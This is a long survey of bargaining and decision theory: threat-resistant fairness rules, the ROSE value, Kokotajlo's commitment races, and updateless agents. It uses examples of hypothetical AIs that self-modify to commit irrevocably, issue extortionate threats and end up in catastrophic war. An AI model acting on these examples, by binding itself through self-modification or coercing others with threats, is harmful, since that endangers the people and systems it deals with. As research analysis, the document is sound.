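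To find such a deal, each side lists possible outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later entry is worse for both sides, but more so for the side that wrote the list. Yudkowsky's example of one side's list, with that side's payoff first, is (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). If the list continues in the same way, its sixth entry is (90, 95). Suppose the second side considers (94, 103) fair, with the payoffs in the same order, and each step down its list lowers its own payoff by 2 and the first side's by 1. Its fifth entry is then also (90, 95), so they can settle there. Either side would have done better by accepting the other's idea of fairness, so neither has gained by insisting on its own.

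The deal is wasteful, since both of the original proposals were better for both sides. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who joined the discussion, suggested giving each side what the other thinks it deserves. Here that would be 94 for the writer and 100 for the other side, which both prefer to 90 and 95. But each side would then determine only the other's payoff, and could reduce it without losing anything itself, either out of malice or as a threat to get its way. Under Yudkowsky's steps, a side that did this would lose something too. According to *Ultimatum game*, Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining rule can both avoid all waste and give nobody a reason to lie about their preferences.

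*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalized the idea. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. Among the outcomes that lie in everyone's fair set, the players choose one where switching to another would not help anyone without hurting someone else. Such an outcome always exists if each player can respond to whatever the others do in a way that keeps the outcome in its own fair set, and if these responses vary smoothly enough. In one example, full cooperation would give two players 1 each, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. Each player will let the other have at most 0.8, minus 0.1 for every point by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. Under these limits, both can get at most about 0.77. That is less than each was first willing to give the other, but far more than the zero they would get if both defected.

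These results assume that both sides take part. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that the step-down avoids conflict without rewarding large demands once both sides have agreed to use it, but objects that one of them may be better off refusing. He imagines two AIs, Friendly, which has good values, and Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy opts out because it doesn't much mind a conflict and is confident that Friendly will back down if there is no step-down. It also expects Friendly to demand more if they agree to step down, because a clash of demands would then be less dangerous.

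Suppose Clippy can demand 70 out of 100 and expects Friendly to give in nine times out of ten. If a conflict gives Clippy nothing, opting out is worth 63 on average. Stepping down from two large demands might leave it with 40. Clippy's confidence may be misplaced, as DiGiovanni says, but it will still opt out if it believes these numbers.

Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part than if it opts out. To trust that promise, Clippy would have to check what Friendly would have demanded in a situation that never arose. This is harder than checking most promises, although access to Friendly's code might help. DiGiovanni now works on ways to make conflict less damaging without requiring the parties to agree on what is fair.

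### The ROSE value

The probabilistic rule and the step-down both start from a fair share, but neither includes a method for finding it. Some well-known methods reward threats. One is the CoCo value (for "cooperative-competitive"), which applies when the players can pay each other. The players first work out what would happen if talks failed and each tried to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. They then choose whatever gives them the largest total and split the gain over the failed-talks outcome equally.

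If talks failed, Alice would press her button, because losing $500 while Bob loses $10,000 puts her $9,500 ahead of him. Avoiding this saves the two of them $10,500, or $5,250 each. Bob therefore has to pay her $4,750, the same amount as under Zeuthen's rule. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous forum writer Diffractor points out that this encourages everyone to invent nastier ways to hurt each other, just to improve their bargaining position. If an option costs you nothing and your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid it, having that option earns you $500.

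Diffractor traces the problem to the CoCo value's assumption that more options can never leave a player worse off. In Chicken, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well because everyone else swerves. If the car is given a steering wheel, other drivers can demand that this driver swerve.

In 2022 Diffractor proposed a replacement, the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"). In its simplest version, one player can act and the other can only pay. The payer asks for the action with the largest total payoff, and gives the actor just enough to match what it could have earned from the action best for itself. Since Alice's best action for herself is to leave the button alone, Bob owes her nothing. If she could earn $300 by cutting down a tree worth $1,000 to him, he would pay her $300 to leave it standing, compared with $650 under the CoCo value.

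When both players can act, the ROSE value averages the results of two imaginary negotiations, with a different player going first in each. The first player chooses a strategy and claims everything except what the second could get by responding selfishly. The second then proposes the plan with the largest total payoff, gives the first player what it claimed, and keeps the rest.

Diffractor proved that the ROSE value stays the same if every player receives buttons that destroy any amount of the others' payoffs without reducing their own. For example, suppose a target can work with a threatener, which earns the threatener 95 and the target 5, or work alone, which earns the target 40 and the threatener nothing. The ROSE value is 60 for the threatener and 40 for the target, so the target works with the threatener and receives an extra 35. Now give the threatener a button that takes 30 from the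 target whatever the target does. Pressing it would reduce the largest total from 100 to 70, and what the target could earn alone from 40 to 10. The difference between the two is still 60, and that is the most the threatener can claim by going first.

The proof assumes that the harm is the same whatever the target does. Diffractor admits that the ROSE value still rewards conditional threats, which include most threats in the ordinary sense. Suppose the threatener can wipe out what the target earns by working alone, and do no harm if the target cooperates. By acting selfishly, the target can now get only 5, so a threatener who goes first claims 95. The threatener still gets 60 when it goes second, which makes its ROSE value 77.5, or 17.5 more than without the threat. Threatening to leave the target at −1,000 would earn it no more, so the ROSE value at least doesn't reward making a threat crueller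 than necessary.

The ROSE value can also treat ordinary trade as extortion. One reader gave the example of a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either hand it over or throw it away. Neither choice earns the baker anything directly, so a customer who values the loaf at several dollars has to pay only a cent. If they agree on a price before the baker spends $1 on ingredients, the price is $1.01, and the baker still makes only a cent of profit.

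When the players can't pay each other, some bargaining problems have several ROSE solutions, and the players may disagree about which to use. Each solution is at least as good for both players as a coin toss whose winner picks its favourite outcome among those that leave the loser no worse off than walking away. Diffractor suggests this comparison as a practical test for any deal. Diffractor's first attempt at a fix for conditional threats turned out to have the same weakness. Diffractor says a second attempt provably avoids it, but that one still needed a lot of work.

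## The race to commit first

Committing first gains nothing against an agent that follows Yudkowsky's probabilistic rule, but it can gain a great deal against one that makes the best of whatever situation it finds itself in, which is how most textbooks describe a rational agent. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that such agents would hurry to bind themselves before they had thought enough, and could end up in disastrous fights as a result. He describes these claims as strong but weakly held, and says he isn't certain the problem is a big one. In September 2020 he added a note calling it one of the most important things to be thinking about.

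### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo's argument is about consequentialists. The word usually refers to people who hold one of a family of moral theories, but he uses it more narrowly, for an agent that chooses entirely by the expected consequences of its actions and doesn't care how its options came about. Suppose Alice has bound herself to press her button unless Bob pays $4,000. A consequentialist in Bob's place ignores that she did this only to get his money. Paying $4,000 is better than losing $10,000, so it pays. An agent that follows Samin's rule about man-made boulders is not a consequentialist in this sense.

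The first premise is that these agents are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and they adapt to whatever incentives others have already set up. A concern for reputation can restrain them. Even a consequentialist child will keep its lunch money from a bully if handing it over would invite much more bullying later. But this restraint fails when a single encounter matters more than all the later ones. (Kokotajlo doesn't count himself as a consequentialist. When a friend at a board game "committed" to making him lose if he made a certain move, he didn't comply.)

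One objection is that people rarely threaten each other or fight costly battles, so perhaps AIs won't either. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could commit itself to lifelong revenge by altering its code, which people can't do at will, and that others would find its threats easier to believe. Some AIs would also be hard to retaliate against. An AI that doesn't expect to live among powerful rivals would have little reason to protect its reputation. And people do make brutal threats, especially where there is no authority to stop them. He wants AIs to be less prone to this than people are.

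Some experimental evidence supports the objection, at least for people. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide 12 euros in a version of the Ultimatum game. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one treatment, the responder could first make a visible, irrevocable commitment to reject anything below a chosen amount. A responder who cared only about money would have committed to 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the same 2 euros as a failed deal. Responders actually committed to about half the money and little more.

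In another treatment both players could commit at the same moment, which is when a clash is most likely. Both committed to about half of the 12 euros. By the late rounds they wasted almost nothing, while pairs who couldn't commit were still losing money to rejected offers. Being able to commit seems to have helped because both players already had the same idea of what to commit to. Two AIs might not share such an idea if they came from different developers or were dividing something less simple than 12 euros.

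### What "first" means

The second premise is that a consequentialist that commits first can largely control one that commits later. In Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. Similarly, a threatener that commits to carrying out its threat gets its concession, unless the target has already committed to not giving in.

Kokotajlo thinks the advantage of committing first can hold even when the same agents meet repeatedly. He cites the folk theorem, a result in game theory that a very wide range of arrangements can last if each player expects to be punished for leaving them. When a reader asked how the theorem supports his point, Kokotajlo answered that it doesn't prove anything but shows how the advantage could arise. If both players start out expecting the first player to punish any departure from its own favourite arrangement, the first player gets that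 arrangement. An early, credible commitment is one way to create that expectation.

For Kokotajlo, who commits "first" depends on which commitments each agent has learned about by the time it chooses, not on clock time. Suppose Alice will bind herself on Friday to demand 60 out of 100. On the Monday before, Bob's program simulates her, predicts this demand and settles for 40. Alice still counts as first, because the program had information about her commitment when it chose, while she had none about its choice. If neither side has learned anything about the other, neither knows of a commitment to give in to, and both can commit to demanding 60.

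One reader doubted that any of this matters much, because raw power counts for more than skill at making threats. The reader argued that the harm a threatener can do limits what it can get from a target, and that a much stronger agent can usually take what it wants without bargaining. Threats would then matter only between agents of similar strength, or where destroying things is much easier than building them. Kokotajlo agreed that power on Earth might become so unequal that bargaining hardly mattered. But he replied that agents that can commit may still do so, and that the pressure to commit early would still lead them to take more risk than is good for them as a group. Both saw an exception in acausal trade, a hypothetical form of bargaining in which force is useless because the agents can't affect each other and can only predict what the other would do.

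### Why the agent that thinks less may win

Schelling's work already contains most of this premise. He rejected the idea that intelligence, skill or strength always helps in bargaining. A man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Threats of mutual destruction don't work on someone who isn't intelligent enough to understand them.

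Ignorance can help too. In the culture where "cross my heart" binds absolutely and people bargain by letter, someone known to be unreachable has an advantage, since no letter can arrive in time to stop that person from committing. A bargainer can even benefit from not knowing how the other side's commitments work, provided the other side realises this and so knows that only its own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

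The essay became a chapter of Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, reissued in 1980. Schelling (1980) described a commitment race in a footnote, suggesting that the right of way might go to whichever driver is first to become fully and visibly insured. That driver no longer has a reason to avoid a crash, so the other must yield, and can't respond by buying the same insurance because no company will now sell it. Schelling also warned that such tactics risk committing one side firmly to a position that the other can't concede enough to meet.

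Wei Dai and Yudkowsky reached the same problem through decision theory in 2009. They were discussing agents that can simulate each other, for which the order of moves in time hardly matters. Wei Dai suggested a "logical order" based on who can simulate whom. If only one of two agents has enough computing power to simulate the other, the weaker agent moves first in this order. It can treat the stronger agent's choice as a response to its own, while the stronger agent has to take the weaker one's choice as given.

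In Chicken or a division of money, this favours the agent that thinks less. A one-line program that always demands 90 out of 100 can't predict anything. A sophisticated consequentialist that simulates it learns that the demand will never change, and accepts 10. Wei Dai called agents like the one-line program "stupid winners" and asked how this could be a reasonable outcome.

Yudkowsky answered that more computing power shouldn't hurt a rational agent, because it can always use less. But Wei Dai pointed out that the agent's opponents may reason the same way and use less too, or may not trust an agent they can't simulate. Yudkowsky still denies that rational agents would get into such races. Moving first also isn't an advantage in every game. In rock-paper-scissors, and often in war, the side that can predict the other's move wins.

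A reader of Kokotajlo's post argued that the race is one for knowledge, which more capable agents will usually win. Kokotajlo agreed that knowledge is part of it, but did not agree that more knowledge always means more power. If an agent that knows nothing commits to going to war unless it gets its way, a better-informed agent that knows about the commitment and is a coward will give in.

### Committing before thinking

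A cowardly agent can end up submitting to another agent's commitment if it learns about it, so it has reason to make its own commitments before it learns much about anyone else. It also has reason to wait, because it may choose better after more thought. The third premise is that the motive to commit early leads each agent to commit sooner than would be best for all of them.

Kokotajlo compares this race to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let it continue. Their combined payoff grows the longer they play, but each player does better by ending the game just before the other would. Each therefore plans to stop one turn before the other, and if they follow this reasoning all the way back, the first player ends the game on the first turn. Similarly, agents that could commit would gain as a group by first learning more about the world and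 each other, but each gains individually by committing a little earlier than the rest.

Becoming updateless would be an especially large step of this kind, since Kokotajlo compares it to making many commitments at once. He resolved to be updateless soon after he learned of the idea, and is now glad he had no way to make the resolution binding. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to tell her parents she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, and he asks readers to imagine how badly that could have gone if she had been able to commit to it.

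Kokotajlo argues that an advanced AI might not see such a mistake coming, because it may make its commitments early, before it is wise in the relevant ways. Even an AI that is wiser than people might make mistakes that people haven't thought of. He hopes that an AI which falls for "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other arguments of the form "do this now, before it's too late", and so be too foolish to hurt anyone, but he wouldn't count on it.

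### How often commitments would clash

A made-up game shows how the size of a demand affects the race. Two parties have 100 to split. Without knowing the other's choice, each decides whether to commit to a demand of 50 + *k*, where *k* is less than 50. If neither commits, they get 50 each. If only one does, it takes 50 + *k* and the other gets 50 − *k*. If both commit, they get nothing.

Suppose the other party commits with probability *p*. Committing then earns (1 − *p*) × (50 + *k*) on average, and not committing earns 50 − *p* × *k*. The two payoffs are equal when *p* = *k*/50, and committing is better when *p* is lower. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both parties follow the same strategy and neither would gain by changing it, each commits with probability *k*/50. They both commit, and so clash, with probability (*k*/50)².

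| Demand | Chance that each party commits | Chance of a clash | Average for each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

If nobody could commit, each party would get 50. The more a lone committed party can take, the less both parties end up with, because a larger prize makes a greater risk worth running. In two other equilibria, one party always commits and the other never does. These waste nothing, but each party would like to be the one that commits, and they need some way to settle who does.

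Kokotajlo's readers also objected that an agent that binds itself gives up the freedom to respond to what it learns later. One reader thought that an agent that really could bind itself would be far more hesitant to do so than a person is to swear an oath. Kokotajlo replied that he had already allowed for this. He said that agents do weigh flexibility against speed, but the race still leads them to favor speed too much.

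In the illustration, the effect of losing flexibility depends on the size of the demand. If the lost flexibility is worth *c*, each party commits with probability (*k* − *c*)/50. With demands of 60, the chance of a clash falls from 4% to 1% when *c* is 5, and neither party commits when *c* is 10. With demands of 90, a loss of 5 only reduces the chance of a clash from 64% to 49%. Each party still gets more on average, about 22 instead of 18, because the loss discourages both from committing.

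Making commitments less likely to clash can make the race worse. Suppose the demands are 60 again, but two commitments clash only 15% of the time, and otherwise the parties still get 50 each. Against a committed party, committing now earns 42.5 on average and holding back earns 40. Against an uncommitted party, committing earns 60 and holding back earns 50. Each party therefore commits, whatever it expects the other to do, and they average 42.5 each. They did better, averaging 48 each, when two commitments were certain to clash, because the danger made them hold back.

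In *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, Miettinen (2022) surveys economic research on commitment attempts that can fail, and concludes that waste may be unavoidable when commitments are costly and uncertain to succeed. The illustration shows how uncertainty alone can make waste unavoidable. If an attempt to commit to 60 works only 10% of the time, each party faces at most a 10% chance that the other is committed, which is below the break-even point of 20%. Both parties therefore always try to commit, which eliminates the two equilibria without waste, and they clash the 1% of the time that both succeed.

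Other models allow a party to back out of its commitment by accepting a penalty. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 that some risk of disagreement is inevitable when each side's penalty is known only to itself and is unlikely to be large. But very large penalties needn't cause waste. In a model by Dutta (2024), the parties either agree at once or make incompatible demands and later accept a penalty to concede. As the penalty grows without limit, the outcomes that the parties would have no reason to renegotiate converge on a single outcome, which wastes nothing. So the danger comes less from strong commitments than from what the parties don't know about each other when they commit.

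### Commitments made in ignorance

Kokotajlo's main example of a disastrous clash involves two AIs that only want to protect themselves. Each thinks for a while about game theory and then modifies itself to resist and severely punish anyone who bullies it, but they define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, learn about each other and become locked in all-out war.

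Both solutions are respectable ways to define a fair deal. The Nash solution picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose the AIs are dividing 100 computers, and the first AI could use all of them but the second could use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI about 67 and the second about 33, which is two thirds of what each could use. If the first AI has bound itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, each sees the other as a bully asking for about 17 computers too many.

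Two AIs can also clash without disagreeing about fairness. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example of successors bound to demand 60% of a resource, the clash comes from the delay before either AI can verify what the other has locked in. Under the example's payoffs, an AI that has seen no commitment yet should still lock in its demand if it thinks there is less than a 20% chance that the other will lock in the same demand before learning of its commitment. For a demand of 90%, the threshold rises to 80%. Faster verification would help, but an AI that wants to win has a reason to commit before it has verified anything.

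### Claims that the other side sees only dimly

A party may also see only imperfectly what the other has done. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a claimant who takes some share of a pie and a responder who sees only an imprecise signal of how much. The responder then either accepts or starts a conflict that leaves both with nothing. One of Wolitzky's examples is China building on contested islands in the South China Sea, where it may be hard to tell whether an installation is for civilian or military use.

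Conflict sometimes breaks out in this model even though each side knows exactly what the other wants. If the responder accepted regardless of the signal it saw, the claimant would take more than the whole pie, leaving the responder with a loss. The responder therefore has to fight whenever the signal is high enough, and noise alone will sometimes make it that high. In every equilibrium where the responder ever accepts, the claimant takes exactly the whole pie. Both would be better off if the claimant took slightly less and could prove it. Saying so doesn't help, because a claimant that had taken more would say the same.

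The risk of conflict grows with the noise. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1% of the pie, Wolitzky's formula implies conflict about 0.3% of the time. The risk rises to about 4.5% when the standard deviation is 10% of the pie, and to about 30% when it is 50%. These figures are for the most peaceful equilibrium in which the responder ever accepts, and they fall towards zero as observation becomes perfect.

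Agents that can read each other's code might therefore expect fewer conflicts of this kind. But each has a reason to limit its own view of the other. Wolitzky finds that when two sides take turns making claims, a party does better if its opponent sees its claims clearly but it sees the opponent's claims poorly. His example is a firm whose skilled lawyers write clear contracts and whose chief executive, as everyone knows, is too busy to look closely at counteroffers. Schelling's unreachable bargainer has the same advantage.

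If the game is played repeatedly and both sides see a signal that is accurate enough, the responder can set a limit that both recognise and deter the claimant from taking everything. When only the responder sees the signal, this deterrence fails for a large class of strategies. If a single rejection also starts a permanent conflict, the chance that the parties are in conflict approaches certainty over time.

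### Do conditional commitments solve the problem?

Several of Kokotajlo's readers thought that agents could avoid this by adding conditions to their commitments. An agent could promise to punish bullies unless it later meets a reasonable agent with a different definition of bullying. Or it could commit only to a procedure in which it and any agent it meets first agree on a model of the world and then apply some bargaining solution to it. Neither agent would then have to act on what it believed years earlier.

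Kokotajlo thought such a commitment might be reasonable, but that it moves the problem to the choice of conditions. An agent may need a long time to think of all the right exceptions. While it is thinking, it may realise that a certain type of agent will threaten it no matter what it commits to. If it is a coward, it will add an exception for that type, which is a way of giving in. He also said that several commitments that once seemed good to him had turned out to be dangerous, so he wanted a stronger reason to think this one was safe.

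One reader proposed that the agent keep to its chosen procedure unless the other side offers reasons that convince a trusted "deliberation module", a part of the agent that examines arguments. Kokotajlo liked this, as long as the module isn't itself a bully or a coward. It would have to reason from general principles instead of asking what would turn out best given its current beliefs. But the other side may not allow time for such reasoning. Another reader imagined an AI buying a car and telling the seller that the deal is off if the seller takes more than ten steps of computation to think about it. Salespeople already do something similar when they make an offer that the customer must accept right away.

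The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a condition that would fit its example exactly. Each AI demands 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment, in which case it backs down. But each may decide to keep its demand unconditional, in case the other sees the condition and exploits it by demanding more. Suppose that two AIs with the condition would settle for 50 each, an AI without it would get 60 from one that has it, and two AIs without it would still get nothing. These are the payoffs from the first row of the table, so each AI drops the condition 20% of the time and they clash 4% of the time, as before.

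## Whether updateless or more capable agents escape the race

Agents race to commit because learning about someone else's commitment can lead them to give in to it. An updateless agent doesn't seem to have this problem. If it learns on Friday that another party has bound itself to demand 60 out of 100, it can follow the plan it would have wanted on Monday, before it knew. It therefore doesn't need to bind itself on Monday and can spend the week thinking, since nothing it learns will weaken its position.

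DiGiovanni includes this claim in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. The claim needs two assumptions that he considers big: that the agent will decide this way when an important choice arrives, and that others can tell it will. Deciding on present information works well almost everywhere else, so the agent would have to break a strong habit in a rare and critical case. It would also have to work out afterwards what it would have chosen beforehand, and others may not believe that it will decide this way.

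### Careless commitments and simultaneous ones

If both assumptions hold, updatelessness prevents one kind of disaster. Kokotajlo's two AIs went to war because one had bound itself to the Nash solution and the other to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and neither had allowed for the other's definition of bullying. An updateless AI could wait until it met the other AI, then work out what it would have committed to if it had known that reasonable agents use both definitions. Its commitment would probably have allowed for both. DiGiovanni agrees that this deals with commitments that were merely careless.

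He thinks the more basic problem remains. Each updateless agent may decide not to let its demand depend on the other's, because an agent that adjusts to large demands will attract them. But if neither demand depends on the other, the two agents are in effect playing Chicken again, choosing at the same time without seeing each other's choice. Each has to rely on its prior, the probabilities it assigned before it learned anything about the other.

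Let *p* now be a driver's prior probability that the other will go straight. With the payoffs used earlier for Chicken, going straight is worth 5 − 105*p* on average, and beats swerving if *p* is below about 4.8%.

| First driver's *p* | Second driver's *p* | What they do | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | Both go straight | −100, −100 |
| 2% | 10% | Only the first goes straight | 5, −1 |
| 10% | 10% | Both swerve | 0, 0 |

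In the first row, the drivers expected to average 2.9 and 1.85, so both made the right choice by their own priors. The break-even point also depends on the payoffs. It rises from 4.8% to about 34% if a driver gets 50 for winning instead of 5, and to about 36% if a driver loses only 10 in a crash instead of 100. An AI that doesn't much mind a conflict will therefore risk one even if it thinks the other side is fairly likely to stand firm.

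Accurate priors would make crashes rare in the original game. If 5 drivers in 104 go straight and everyone knows this, nobody gains by switching, and two drivers crash about once in 433 encounters. Crashes would be frequent only if drivers were wrong about each other. In other bargaining problems, clashes can be common even when beliefs are accurate. In the earlier game of splitting 100, parties who could commit to demanding 90 clashed 64% of the time, even though each knew how likely the other was to commit.

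### What an agent lets its actions depend on

The researcher Martín Soto, who has worked on updatelessness with Abram Demski, thinks agents face a trade-off that no decision theory removes. An agent usually acts better if its actions depend on what it learns, but others who can predict how it will respond to them can use this to steer it. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver who plans to swerve only if the other goes straight will never crash, but anyone who knows the plan can go straight and win. Planning to go straight regardless may scare others into swerving, but it leads to a crash with anyone who has the same plan.

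Soto points out that an agent can learn too much just by thinking. Wondering what the other driver will do is a very rough simulation of that driver, and an agent can learn a little about what to expect even from basic game theory. An agent might notice that more thought could give it a reason to yield, and commit at once to avoid finding that reason. Demski has described two such agents as racing to make the most uninformed decision.

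Soto argues that an agent can't avoid others' influence by learning everything first and then choosing which information to use. The procedure for choosing would itself depend on all the information, so others could still influence the agent through it. If the procedure ignored the information, the agent would be back to relying on its prior.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise this description of updatelessness. In his view, an updateless agent that learns something reacts as its past self would have wanted in that situation, so it never has to stay ignorant. Information could harm such an agent only if some perverse agent punished it for having learned something, at a loss to itself.

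Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn whatever they like, and said he had perhaps caricatured them by calling them scared of information. But they still have to decide in advance which later choices will depend on what they learn. A driver whose prior is that most others are timid will plan to ignore their commitments, and one whose prior is that most are reckless will plan to yield. Two drivers of the first kind will crash, even though neither avoided learning anything.

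Soto seems to have the stronger argument. Yudkowsky's reply shows that an updateless agent can learn safely, but not that two updateless agents will make compatible plans. His own plan is to yield just rarely enough that nobody profits from committing. One of Soto's readers proposed this for Chicken, as a response to a driver who has already committed to going straight. Soto asked why an agent would risk a crash once it knows the other driver won't swerve, and why it would expect the other to accept its idea of fairness. The other agent might instead punish anyone whose idea of fairness wasn't close enough to its own.

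He also compares strong updatelessness to staking everything on one's prior. A gambler who bets everything on each favourable bet has the highest average winnings but will almost certainly go broke, while one who bets a fixed share lasts longer. A driver who goes straight because *p* is 2% has about an even chance of crashing within 35 encounters, even if the 2% is correct. Agents that respond to what they see might therefore outlast updateless ones, unless others exploit them so heavily that they lose most of what they have. Soto doesn't know which effect is larger.

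### Possibilities the agent never considered

An agent's prior can also leave out a possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility its plan didn't allow for. A closed-minded agent carries on with the old plan. An open-minded one works out what probability it should have given the new possibility at the start, and switches to the plan that would have been best by that revised prior.

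Their example is a game of Chicken between a driver and a predictor that moves first, already knowing exactly how the driver will respond. The driver gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only the driver does, and −10 in a crash. The predictor swerves if the driver would go straight even after seeing the predictor go straight, so the driver gets 0. Otherwise the predictor goes straight, and the driver swerves and gets −1. The driver's best plan against this predictor is therefore never to swerve.

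Suppose some predictors are "crazy" and go straight no matter what. If *c* is the prior probability of meeting one, never swerving is worth −10*c* on average. A driver who swerves whenever the predictor goes straight gets −1 against either type, which is better if *c* is above 1/10.

Suppose next that the driver has never thought of crazy predictors. It plans never to swerve and expects the predictor to give way. It thinks of the crazy type only after it sees the predictor drive straight on. An agent that acted on what it now sees would swerve, since −1 beats −10. An open-minded updateless driver first asks what *c* should have been before the game began. It swerves if the answer is 20%, but if the answer is 5% it goes straight and crashes, because never swerving would have been worth −0.5 beforehand and the alternative −1.

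A normal predictor can exploit this. If it foresees that the driver will settle on 20% and swerve, it will go straight to make the driver think of crazy predictors. The driver then gets −1 from a predictor that would otherwise have given way. The driver could protect itself by keeping the old plan whenever a change would let someone exploit it, but it would then crash into every crazy predictor. With *c* at 20%, it would average −2 instead of −1. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best plan by its revised prior and be impossible to exploit in this way. They would rather accept some exploitation.

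This is a sensible way to handle oversights, but much depends on how the driver chooses *c*. If it divides its belief equally between the two types, *c* is 50% and the driver swerves. If it considers how such predictors would have evolved, it might choose a much lower figure. A popular rule for revising beliefs in these cases keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same, but doesn't directly constrain the probability of the new one. Two open-minded agents could therefore think of the same possibility, give it different weights and still clash.

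An open-minded agent may also have reasons to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest that others might find a fixed plan easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. An agent that closed its mind for this reason would be committing early. A commenter who defends open-mindedness argues that an open-minded agent can decide to close its mind if it has specific reasons to expect harm from staying open, such as other agents who would punish openness. The commenter thinks it would be arbitrary to assume such harm without specific reasons.

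### Facts an agent could work out by thinking

Whether crazy predictors exist is an empirical question, but much of what agents might learn about each other in a race is logical, such as what a program will do when run. Soto shows that the same trade-off arises with logical facts by replacing the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. Suppose that if the trillionth digit is even, a predictor will pay an agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over $100 had the digit been odd. An agent that thinks odd and even equally likely will plan to pay, as it would before a coin toss. If it first works out that the digit is odd, and then acts on what it knows, it will refuse.

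To be updateless about this, the agent has to keep giving weight to a case it can now prove is impossible, and work out what would have happened in that case, including what other agents would have done. Nobody has a settled theory of how to do this. Macé and colleagues leave logical uncertainty to future work, so their method doesn't yet cover an agent that discovers, by analysing another agent's code, that the other will never yield.

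One of Soto's readers suggested drawing a line between the two kinds of information. An agent would always update on what it computes, but never on what it observes. It would then have no reason to avoid thinking, and the reader expected commitment races to end in a reasonable way. Soto objected that the line isn't sharp. (If an agent reads the result of a calculation from a screen, has it computed something or observed it?)

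Soto worried more that other agents might not follow the rule. An agent that always updates on what it works out will yield once it works out that the other side won't, so the other side gains by being an agent that won't yield. If Soto were very sure that everyone else would pass up this advantage, he would too, but he doesn't think this is very likely. The reader accepted that an agent that always updates would lose some value, but preferred this to the difficulties of being updateless about logic.

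### Why should the other side be the one to respond?

A policy is unresponsive if it doesn't change with what the other party does or has committed to. Always refusing threats is an unresponsive policy, and it protects a target only from threateners who respond to it. In the table below, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob, as she did before she read his program. She either threatens people regardless of their policy or threatens only those she can see would pay. Her payoff comes first.

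| | Bob always refuses | Bob always pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens everyone** | −$500, −$10,000 | $1,000, −$1,000 |
| **Alice threatens only those who would pay** | $0, $0 | $1,000, −$1,000 |

If Alice threatens only those who would pay, Bob does best to refuse, and she makes no threat. If she threatens everyone, Bob does best to pay. In either case, neither would gain by changing policy alone. Each would like the other to adapt, so Bob would like to be known for refusing whatever Alice does, and Alice for threatening whatever Bob does. If both try this at once, she threatens and he refuses, which is the top left cell.

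This is the core of DiGiovanni's objection to the policy he calls the Fair Policy, which is to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. The policy works if the other side chooses its own policy in response. But the agent using it has deliberately avoided choosing its policy in response to the other side's, so that others can't exploit it, and it therefore can't be very confident that the other side will respond to its policy. A threatener could expect many targets to give in to unconditional demands, and so make one. A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk raised the same problem in reply to Samin.

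Yudkowsky doubts that capable agents would enter commitment races, which he thinks happen only between agents who will "act like idiots" when they meet someone who appears to be committed. Committing to an unfair demand gains nothing against an agent that follows his probabilistic rule. According to a related argument, which DiGiovanni attributes to Udell, a bot that beats Yudkowsky in a race by modifying itself must have done so before it understood why self-modification is valuable, so it won only by accident.

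Agents who all reasoned like Yudkowsky and had similar ideas of fairness would probably seldom race to commit first. But an agent preparing for its first encounter doesn't know that it belongs to such a population. If it believes that 95% of others would let it take 90 out of 100, and that conflict would do it little harm, demanding 90 is a reasonable gamble. It may lose badly against the other 5% without having reasoned badly. The agent could be called an idiot only for its prior or its values, and DiGiovanni sees no guarantee that every powerful AI will have sensible ones.

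### What might tip the balance towards targets

With the payoffs in the table, the threatener is in a stronger position than the target, even though she loses money by carrying out a threat. Bob does better by refusing only if fewer than 10% of the people who might threaten him would do so whether or not he refuses, since refusing then costs him less than $1,000 on average. Alice can make money by threatening everyone as long as fewer than two thirds of her targets refuse. If pressing the button cost her $9,000 instead of $500, she could tolerate only 10% refusing. The threatener's loss from carrying out a threat therefore helps the target most when it is nearly as large as the target's own loss, as in a crash in Chicken.

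But Alice has a safer option if she can read policies. If half of her targets refuse, threatening everyone earns her $250 per target on average, while threatening only those who would pay earns her $500. If threateners adapt to this before the targets do, they will threaten only the targets who would pay, and targets will then do better by refusing.

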